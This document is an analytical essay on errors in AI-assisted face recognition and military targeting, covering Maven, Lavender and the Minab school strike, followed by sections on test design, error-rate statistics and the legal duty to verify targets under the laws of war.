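One of the 15 is Jalil Richardson. In April 2025, someone in Jacksonville, Florida, sold a stolen car in a supermarket car park. Investigators ran surveillance footage through face recognition software, which returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". Such a score measures similarity, not the chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. He says he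 lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

Other cases have the same gap. Police arrested Robert Dillon over an attempted child abduction after the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search using grainy footage, although he lived and worked 300 miles from the scene. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail on a warrant from Maryland, which her lawyers say she had never visited. A Tennessee woman who also spent six months in jail is suing over her arrest, and her complaint alleges that North Dakota police had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Checking where a suspect was on the day takes no technical skill, and an employer's records provide evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face.

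Apart from the match, Reason found only one other investigative step in Richardson's case, a photo line-up that officers showed to the witness and the witness's brother. A line-up held after a face search is largely not independent evidence. If the offender is not in the collection that the software searches, it may return an innocent look-alike, and the witness may then pick this person for the same reason the software did. The ACLU adds that the police choose the other photographs to resemble the suspect, not the offender, so the look-alike may well be the closest match to what the witness remembers.

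In another invented example, a witness picks the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time. If the police suspected an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick him 5% of the time. A pick would then multiply the odds that the suspect is guilty by 12 (60/5). If software had selected the innocent man because he resembled the offender, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A second witness to the same crime would add little, because the resemblance would mislead both.

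A better algorithm would reduce false matches, but it would not have helped in the later Jacksonville case that McConvey describes. The offender there had stolen the photographs, which really did show the man the police arrested.

The sheriff in Jacksonville, T.K. Waters, has said he would throw out an officer who offered him a face match as the sole grounds for an arrest. His office denies that the match was the deciding factor in Richardson's case. In Detroit, a 2024 settlement requires police to have independent evidence beyond a lead from the software before they can obtain a warrant. Eurasia Review suggests testing such evidence by removing the match from the file and seeing what still connects the person to the crime. By Reason's account, nothing would remain in Richardson's case, because only the match had put him in the line-up.

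## Targeting cases from Syria, Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Reporters could reconstruct Jalil Richardson's arrest from police files and his employer's time cards. No comparable records are public for the air strikes in which the American and Israeli militaries have reportedly used AI. Most details come from survivors, monitoring groups and unnamed officials, and the militaries dispute parts of these accounts.

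The software used in Syria, Somalia and Iran was Maven, a name that covers both Project Maven's image models and the Maven Smart System. The Smart System, made by Palantir, combines the models' detections with other intelligence, and staff use it to draw up target lists and plan strikes. If the record for a school building is wrong, the system can put the school on a target list even if no model misread an image.

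### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that most American surveillance was pointed at the compound, but Maven's image detection found the labourers' vehicle, which human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off the right arm of the third man, Barakat, and left him with only partial use of his left hand.

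This account relies on Barakat's description of the attack to the American broadcaster NPR soon afterwards and on Katrina Manson's book about Maven, which first made the system's part in it public in 2026. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. It has published nothing that would confirm or rule out that the vehicle Maven detected was Barakat's.

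If the model detected the vehicle, it made no mistake, because a vehicle was there. The alleged error concerns who was inside, which an image model that finds vehicles cannot determine. The commander may have treated a vehicle's presence near the raid as a sign of hostile intent. What else he knew and how long he had to decide are not public.

Better detection can increase the number of civilians killed if identification does not improve as well. Suppose nine civilian vehicles pass near a raid, and the commander wrongly judges a third of those he knows about to be hostile. If his observers notice three vehicles, he attacks one, but if software finds all nine, he attacks three. A test of the software would record an improvement because it detected three times as many vehicles as the observers did.

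### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's models arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that housed American special forces. Developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars.

Airwars compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. The numbers appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the investigation Airwars published with The Intercept. The deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from the first two rows.

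| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but that rise is less certain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, but this is based on only roughly nine such strikes in the first period and a little over 30 in the second, so chance alone could produce the difference.

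Maven was one of several changes. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that required near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries. The investigation likewise linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm a commander may accept.

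The increase seems to have begun before Maven could have caused it. An archived article in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* counts at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as in the year before. Maven was in Somalia only for the last weeks of that year. But these figures combine the two countries, so they do not show how much of the early increase was in Somalia.

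The new rules took effect about nine months before the software arrived, so Airwars' "before" period mixes 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would partly solve this problem but leave fewer strikes to count. Ideally, researchers would know which strikes used Maven, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

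Adjusting for the number of strikes could also hide an effect of the software. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the increase from 64 strikes to 153. If it did, it could have caused civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate. Shabibi (2026), in The Intercept's version of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the same numbers are not proof that Maven increased it.

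US Africa Command confirms six civilian deaths in Somalia over all its years of operations, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to figures from The Guardian cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. Looser rules could widen this gap. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that under relaxed standards the military may count more of the civilians it kills as combatants.

### Lavender in Gaza

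The main source on Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and worked with AI in targeting. All six spoke anonymously, and no outsider has been able to examine the system.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to find other people with similar characteristics. One source who had worked with the team that trained it complained that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defence workers, who do rescue work and firefighting. A model trained on such labels would tend to give high scores to other rescue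 workers.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The number kept changing because it depended on the army's threshold. One source said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. Officers also described constant pressure from their superiors to supply more targets.

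About two weeks into the war, staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not affiliated with Hamas. In a population of some 2.2 million, that is a false positive rate of less than 0.2%, which could make the system look highly accurate.

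A random sample of this size would normally measure precision to within three or four percentage points, but only for the list as it stood that day and by the checkers' definition of affiliation. If they classed a civil defence worker as an operative, his listing counted as correct. Lowering the threshold later would have raised the error rate above 10%.

Human review apparently removed few of the errors. Sources said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, the twenty analysts in the earlier workload example could have reviewed all 37,000 names in one 12-hour day. Checking a target's sex can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, a militant's male cousin or a man who has inherited a militant's phone. Abraham's sources mentioned all three as typical errors.

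A correct identification did not protect the people around the target either. Two sources said that, early in the war, the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A separate tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man had entered his family's home. Sometimes he had left by the time the bomb fell. No public count shows how many people died because of a Lavender score, so the harm caused by wrong identifications cannot be separated from the harm caused by the army's willingness to kill bystanders.

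In a statement to The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a 2023 lecture in which an officer of the Israeli signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used the tool in the 2021 fighting and that people made the final decisions.

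The lecture makes it hard to believe that the military had no such tool, but it does not confirm the figures for the later war. The 37,000 names, the 10% error rate and the 20 seconds still rest on the accounts of the unnamed officers. The officers agree on the main points, and some admitted taking part in the practices they described. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the sample check and the definition of "affiliated" that the staff used.

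### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, in which unnamed officials described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation. Several other outlets have repeated these findings from the same reporting, adding little independent confirmation.

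The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating it from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The American military's record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged a note about them, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database's automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

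The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, but its age does not fully explain the mistake. Imagery from 2019 would already have shown the walls and probably the playground, so people either did not look closely or did not act on what they saw.

In early 2026, the uncorrected record went into the Maven Smart System with the records of other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing such lists, which includes matching each target to the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes. That time does not include final approval, and nobody has published how long reviewers spent on the school.

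Time was certainly short. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

The Pentagon had also lost most of its staff for preventing civilian deaths. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school, partly because planners had not involved them. Their review had become routine but was not mandatory. Target vetting, a further check of the underlying intelligence, is also optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

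The officials who described the investigation were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have saved the school, but a review would have assigned someone to find out who used the buildings in and around the compound. The school operated openly, had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

### Who was responsible for the error?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), written less than three weeks after the strike, draws on former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the compound was probably on a list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, people overlooked new walls and failed to record public information, and software that compared old and new satellite pictures might have caught the change. Reviewers could have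 requested this comparison only if something had already made them suspicious.

The officials who later described the Pentagon investigation agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but they also blamed excessive reliance on AI. They said staff had trusted Maven to perform a check that, as far as is known, it did not perform. They did not claim that a model had misidentified the school as a naval base.

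Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing indicates its software failed at Minab. People familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

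These readings conflict less than their proponents suggest. A human error made years before the war explains why the record was wrong, but not why so many people acted on it in February 2026. The compressed schedule, the missing reviewers and the mistaken belief about Maven explain that better. Palantir may be right about its contract, but an officer at a screen would not learn from the contract what the software leaves unchecked. If the system had displayed the date each site was last verified, the officer would have had a reason to question the record.

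The people offering the explanations also have interests to protect. Palantir sells the software and now employs several former senior officers. Officials in a military accused of war crimes may prefer to spread the blame across databases and programs. The same article notes that political leaders cut Centcom's staff and ordered a rapid assault, and blaming faulty AI would partly excuse them.

The role of language models is also unclear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes Claude as summarising documents, and says such models are still far from able to make targeting decisions. No published evidence shows that Claude recommended the school as a target or read the 2019 note.

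### The dead and the official response

Nobody has published a final, independently verified death toll. Human Rights Watch (2026) could not safely speak to witnesses or families shortly after the strike because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet and restricted communications. DeCamp (2026) reports the prosecutor's count in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, and Gulf News reports the state media's count in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Stewart and Ali (2026) give the highest figure in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet, reports the United Nations count in *UN Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ for US War Crimes in Iran*, but that count is close to the others.

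| Origin of the count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September 2026 | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | most |
| Iranian officials, as reported in July 2026 | more than 175 | not given separately |

The prosecutor's list also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The death tolls may vary partly because the sources count different groups of people, but all are above 150.

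On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base next door. The mission found no evidence that the school was in military use. It judged the failure to verify the target reckless rather than merely negligent, because the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

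The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but the Pentagon officials described an old record of a naval facility. Both accounts could be true, since a planner who believed that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard would have readily accepted a report of a commander there. However, if that report was the main reason for the strike, updating the database might not have prevented it.

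The White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* reports that President Trump said "Mistakes are made" in June 2026, but on 24 June he also said he did not think the missile was American. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, but the UN mission found that a wall had separated the school from the base for years.

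In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold back the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike until after the 3 November elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carries this account and the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was still under way. Officials had said that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the report within 30 days of completion, but would let the Pentagon decide when the report is complete. By 22 November, the Pentagon had still not stated the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

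### Errors a model makes and errors it passes on

A model makes an error when it draws a wrong conclusion from its input, as when Lavender, by the officers' account, gave a policeman a militant's score. It passes on an error when its input is already wrong, as at Minab. The distinction matters for the remedy, because a more accurate image model would not have corrected the entry for the school. It matters less for the number of deaths, which depends on how many targets a force attacks and on how well people review them:

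*wrong strikes = N × e × m*

Here N is the number of proposed targets, e is the share of them that are wrong, and m is the share of wrong targets that reviewers fail to catch. Suppose an army proposes 100 targets a day, 2% of them are wrong because its records are out of date, and reviewers miss 20% of those errors. It then carries out 100 × 2% × 20% = 0.4 wrong strikes a day. With new planning software, it proposes 1,000 targets a day. Reviewers have less time for each and assume the software has checked the records, so they miss 80% of the errors. The army now carries out 1,000 × 2% × 80% = 16 wrong strikes a day, forty times as many, although the software has not misclassified anything.

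Speed also removes the chance to learn from the first mistake. At 100 targets a day, the army would need ten days to attack the same 1,000 targets. If it discovered an outdated record after the first wrong strike, it could suspend the list and check the remaining targets. When it attacks all 1,000 in one day, every wrong strike may have happened before anyone has examined the first. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, but hundreds of other missiles may have been on their way by then.

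Palantir's defence is therefore correct on a narrow point but leaves out part of the risk. A buyer who asks only for the model's error rate learns only the part of e that the model adds. She also needs to know how the software will change the number of targets and the quality of review.

### Can these systems reduce civilian harm?

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The claim is plausible, because people also make targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. In 1991, American forces mistakenly bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people, according to the senators' letter that Stewart and Ali describe. The crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* reportedly rejected a correct answer from the ship's computer.

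Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which in his view have rare, horrific accidents but far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can compare a car company's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, but no army has published civilian deaths per strike with and without AI. The one outside attempt to approximate this comparison, for Somalia, cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the change in rules. Albergotti points out that automation increases the possible number of strikes, so total deaths could rise even if each strike became safer.

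The most specific evidence comes from the aftermath of Minab, when Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The person gave no numbers, so it is impossible to tell how many anomalies were real errors or whether any would have led to a strike on civilians.

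There is still a good reason to expect such a tool to help. When software searches for targets, a false positive can kill someone. When it searches for reasons not to attack, a false positive usually costs a delay, so the army can set a low threshold and accept many false alerts. In the example, 20 of the 1,000 records are out of date. Suppose that a program compares every record with recent satellite pictures and public maps, finds 90% of the outdated ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags

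*20 × 90% + 980 × 5% = 18 + 49 = 67 records*

Only about a quarter of these alerts are correct, but reviewing all 67 for two hours each takes 134 staff hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. If analysts resolve every flagged case correctly, two outdated records remain instead of 20.

The two remaining faulty records are dangerous because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from the 931 sound records that the program also left unflagged. A hurried reviewer may take the absence of a warning as proof that someone has checked the site. Some Central Command staff apparently made that assumption about Maven when it had no warning function, and they would have more reason to make it now.

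## Testing before use and the legal duties to verify

Palantir's new checks in Maven will miss some outdated records, and only a test can show how many. Models that propose targets, match faces or detect guns also make errors that only a test can measure. But a test on convenient data can make a bad model look good. The law of armed conflict obliges attackers to verify their targets, but it sets no maximum error rate for a model.

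### What a random split hides

Developers commonly split one collection of data at random into a part for training and a part for testing, as Colijn and Podar describe. For military video, this makes the test much too easy. In an invented example, an army films vehicles on 50 drone flights and keeps 200 consecutive frames from each. Developers set aside a random fifth of the 10,000 frames for the test. Most frames look almost the same as the frames before and after them. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 20% × 20%, or 4%, so about 96% of the test frames have a near-copy in the training data. A model that had only memorised its training frames would therefore score well.

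The developers could set aside ten whole flights instead. If each flight filmed different vehicles, the model would be tested on vehicles that were not in its training data, and its score would probably drop. If all 50 flights took place over one valley in June, even the lower score would overstate how well the model works in other places. To learn how the model performs in winter or in another country, the developers need footage filmed in those conditions.

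A test on 2,000 frames from ten flights is also much smaller than it looks. A model that mistakes a shed for a tank will probably do so in every frame that shows the shed, so the frames from one flight may count as little more than one independent case.

### Testing under the conditions of use

Test footage should come from the sensor the troops will use, with its vibration, compression and dirty lens. It should also contain as much clutter as the area of use, and testers should calculate precision with the base rate they expect there. They also need separate results for each condition and each group of people, like those the National Physical Laboratory published for face recognition.

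Old footage cannot show how well a model works against an enemy who is trying to fool it. To test this, the army can give a second team the model and a few weeks to try to fool it with nets, paint and decoys. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, warns that separate test teams can each approve a system that is unsafe as a whole. For example, security testers may look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts, and neither tries an altered image that would make the robot move dangerously. If the second team cannot fool the model, the army knows only that this team found no way to do it in the time it had.

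Tests should also include the people who review alerts. Testers can mix known false alerts with correct ones and count how many of the false ones reviewers approve. With 100 false alerts, the result will usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate at which reviewers approve false alerts. But reviewers who notice that half of the alerts are false will check more carefully than usual. If only one alert in ten is false, testers need 1,000 alerts to include 100 false ones, and reviewing them at 29 minutes each takes about 480 staff hours.

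### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. This limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Each error testers observe raises the number of trials they need to make the same claim.

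| Errors observed | Trials to support "below 1%" | Trials to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. They also need separate trials for false positives and false negatives.

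Many good models fail a small test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A manufacturer confident in its model should therefore want a larger test, which the model can pass despite one or two errors.

The numbers apply only to the mix of conditions in the trials. An army that wants to use the model in ten conditions, such as snow, fog, night and dense towns, needs 300 trials without an error in each, or 3,000 in total, to claim an error rate below 1% in every one. To be 95% confident that all ten claims are true, it needs about 530 trials per condition, or 5,300 in total. To claim an error rate below 0.1% in each condition, it needs at least 30,000 trials. If a test crew can stage 20 independent trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days and 30,000 take more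 than four years.

An army can easily record thousands of farmyards and empty roads to look for false positives, but it has few chances to film an adversary's newest missile launcher. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect. The army can then approve the model only for the conditions it has tested. Their framework requires developers to show that a system works without unacceptable risk within a defined scope, which can be as narrow as the evidence requires. The framework is a proposal, and the paper does not measure whether it reduces errors.

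### Monitoring, old records and updates

Approval should also lapse if nobody keeps checking the model. Kapusta and colleagues list worn sensors, changed surroundings and deliberate deception among the reasons performance declines after release. Colijn and Podar add new uniforms and changes in the legal definition of a target.

The number of alerts is the simplest thing to monitor, but it can stay the same while precision falls sharply. In another invented case, a model raises 100 alerts a day, of which 90 are correct. Then the enemy withdraws half its tanks, and fog makes more sheds look like tanks. The model still raises 100 alerts a day, but only 45 are correct. To notice this, the army has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of alerts every week, along with some objects that raised no alert. Alerts that did not lead to an attack are the easiest to check, because the object is still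 there. The army should decide beforehand what result will make it suspend the model, since a commander in mid-campaign will be reluctant to switch it off.

Target records need similar checks, as the case of the school in Minab showed. Suppose that 1% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 change from military to civilian use each year. If nobody checks the list for seven years, about 68 records will be wrong. If staff recheck every building once a year, about five will be wrong at any given time. At two hours a building, annual checks would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time analyst. Developers could also block the software from proposing sites whose last check is too old. However, a recent check date doesn't guarantee that a record is correct, because staff reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it. The record should therefore state what the reviewer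 looked at and when.

A model may need to be approved again after each update, because the new version can fail where the old one succeeded. It may make 80 errors on a test where the old version made 100, but 50 of the 80 may be on pictures that the old version got right. Users who have learned where the old version fails will trust the new one in the wrong places. Maven's software platform changed more than 50 times in ten months, and running 3,000 new trials for each change would have been impossible. Developers can test each version on stored recordings at little cost and save live trials for large changes. They should keep some recordings out of development, because a model that they repeatedly adjust to pass one test will eventually do better on that test than in real use.

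### What the law of armed conflict requires

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives |
| 50 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian |
| 52 | In case of doubt, presume that a school, home or place of worship is not in military use |
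| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify targets, and cancel an attack if the target proves not to be military |
| 36 | Determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including Britain, Russia, Ukraine and every member of the European Union. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. All three must still distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions, because, as SIPRI notes, these duties are also part of customary law, which binds every party to a conflict. It is less clear whether customary law requires the weapons reviews described in Article 36. The United States conducts such reviews under its own policy.

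States also disagree about how much doubt requires a commander to presume that someone is a civilian. Britain holds that the presumption in Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon's 2015 law-of-war manual said customary law contained no such presumption, but a 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

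None of these articles sets a numerical threshold. If an army attacks everyone on a list with a precision of 90%, it knows that one person in ten is not a fighter, but not which one. SIPRI's analysis suggests that this precision does not remove doubt about each person, though a commander might argue that it does, because a model's output is only a statistical correlation and cannot replace the judgement in context that the law requires. On this reading, a high score is a reason to look for evidence about a particular person, and that evidence is needed before an attack.

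The word "feasible" in Article 57 leaves similar room for argument. Many states take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide can do little to verify a target. Planners who prepare a list for the first day of a war have much more time, and if they propose more targets than their staff can check, they have created the shortage of time themselves. The unchecked targets remain unverified even if, as the planners may argue, a fast and massive first strike shortens the war or saves their own troops.

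Armies seldom publish how they verified a target or how often they were wrong, so it is difficult to measure whether these duties reduce attacks on the wrong targets. Minab is a reminder that people may not verify a target even when the law requires it.

### Bias as a legal question

No rule of humanitarian law mentions bias, so SIPRI asks what the existing duties require when a model makes more errors for some groups than for others. Misidentifying civilians can lead to a breach of the duty of distinction, and overlooking them can lead to an attack that causes excessive civilian harm, which the law also prohibits.

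Whether a wrong result is a breach depends largely on what the attacker could have foreseen. According to figures SIPRI cites, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict. An army that counts civilians with a model trained on pre-war data can hardly claim that this change was unforeseeable. SIPRI regards acting on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further as a failure to take feasible precautions. Negligence may be enough for a breach, even if nobody intended the harm.

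By that reasoning, test results matter legally, because if an army finds that its model misses people in wheelchairs twice as often as other people, it can foresee the harm. An army might be tempted to skip an obvious test to avoid knowing this, but skipping it may itself be negligent. Bruun and Bo therefore suggest that reducing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

Lawyers disagree about how far the law limits targeting criteria. Some believe that the criteria must allow each person or object to be assessed individually, so broad criteria such as age and sex are hard to justify. Others think that the law gives armed forces wide discretion. SIPRI argues that this discretion doesn't extend to unreasonable criteria that produce foreseeable, systematic errors. It is also unsettled whether the ban on "adverse distinction", humanitarian law's closest equivalent to a ban on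 discrimination, covers attacks, though it certainly covers the treatment of prisoners.

Recognition of surrender is particularly hard to test. SIPRI's workshop discussed a hypothetical munition that circles over an area and holds fire when it detects arms raised above a head. Participants noted that ways of surrendering differ between cultures and that training data contain few examples. Under the sample-size rule, testers would need 300 trials without a miss for each gesture, with different people, clothes and backgrounds, to claim that the munition overlooks fewer than 1% of surrenders. They would have to use actors, who may not move like frightened or wounded soldiers. The experts broadly agreed that a weapon unable to recognise such local gestures could not lawfully attack people.

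SIPRI recommends that weapons reviews examine the training data and test for unequal results across groups. Reviewers may be unable to do this if a private company built the underlying model and keeps its data secret. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to the training data, but SIPRI could not establish how many states share this view. Its report does not measure how much such reviews would lower error rates.

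### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 clearly covers autonomous weapons. Whether it covers decision support software is disputed, because the software does not fire anything and a person makes the formal decision. Those who want to exclude such software point out that maps, spreadsheets and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and that no army could legally review each of them.

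However, Article 36 covers a new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that it should include decision support systems that affect how a force complies with humanitarian law. Software that helps propose a thousand targets in a day can change how a force fights more than a new rifle would. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, similarly argues that American policy should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

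The second position is more convincing for software that names or ranks targets. A map isn't used to select people for attack, so reviewers could include the ranking software and leave the map out. They would also have to review more than the model, because the officers who described Lavender said the number of people it marked rose and fell with the threshold. A review that approved the model and left the threshold to headquarters would have left out much of what determined who was marked.

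Even if a state concludes that no review is necessary, Article 57 still requires the person who orders the attack to verify the target. A review could make this easier by showing her where the software fails. Outsiders can't easily judge how many mistakes reviews prevent, because states rarely publish the results.

### The American rules

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023), which covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and test it again if its behaviour changes through machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that commanders and operators must receive training on the system's limits, and that trained operators must be able to understand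 its displays readily. As written, these rules meet several of the requirements for a good test, but they set no error rate, and software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside them unless it is part of a weapon system.

Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that no weapon had required this review up to March 2019. In 2023 an official said the process had begun under the new version of the policy, but the Pentagon would not discuss particular weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has stopped or improved any weapon.

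The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing. Coons and Reed's proposed *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would put review and verification requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI into law, so that a defence secretary could not change them by memo.

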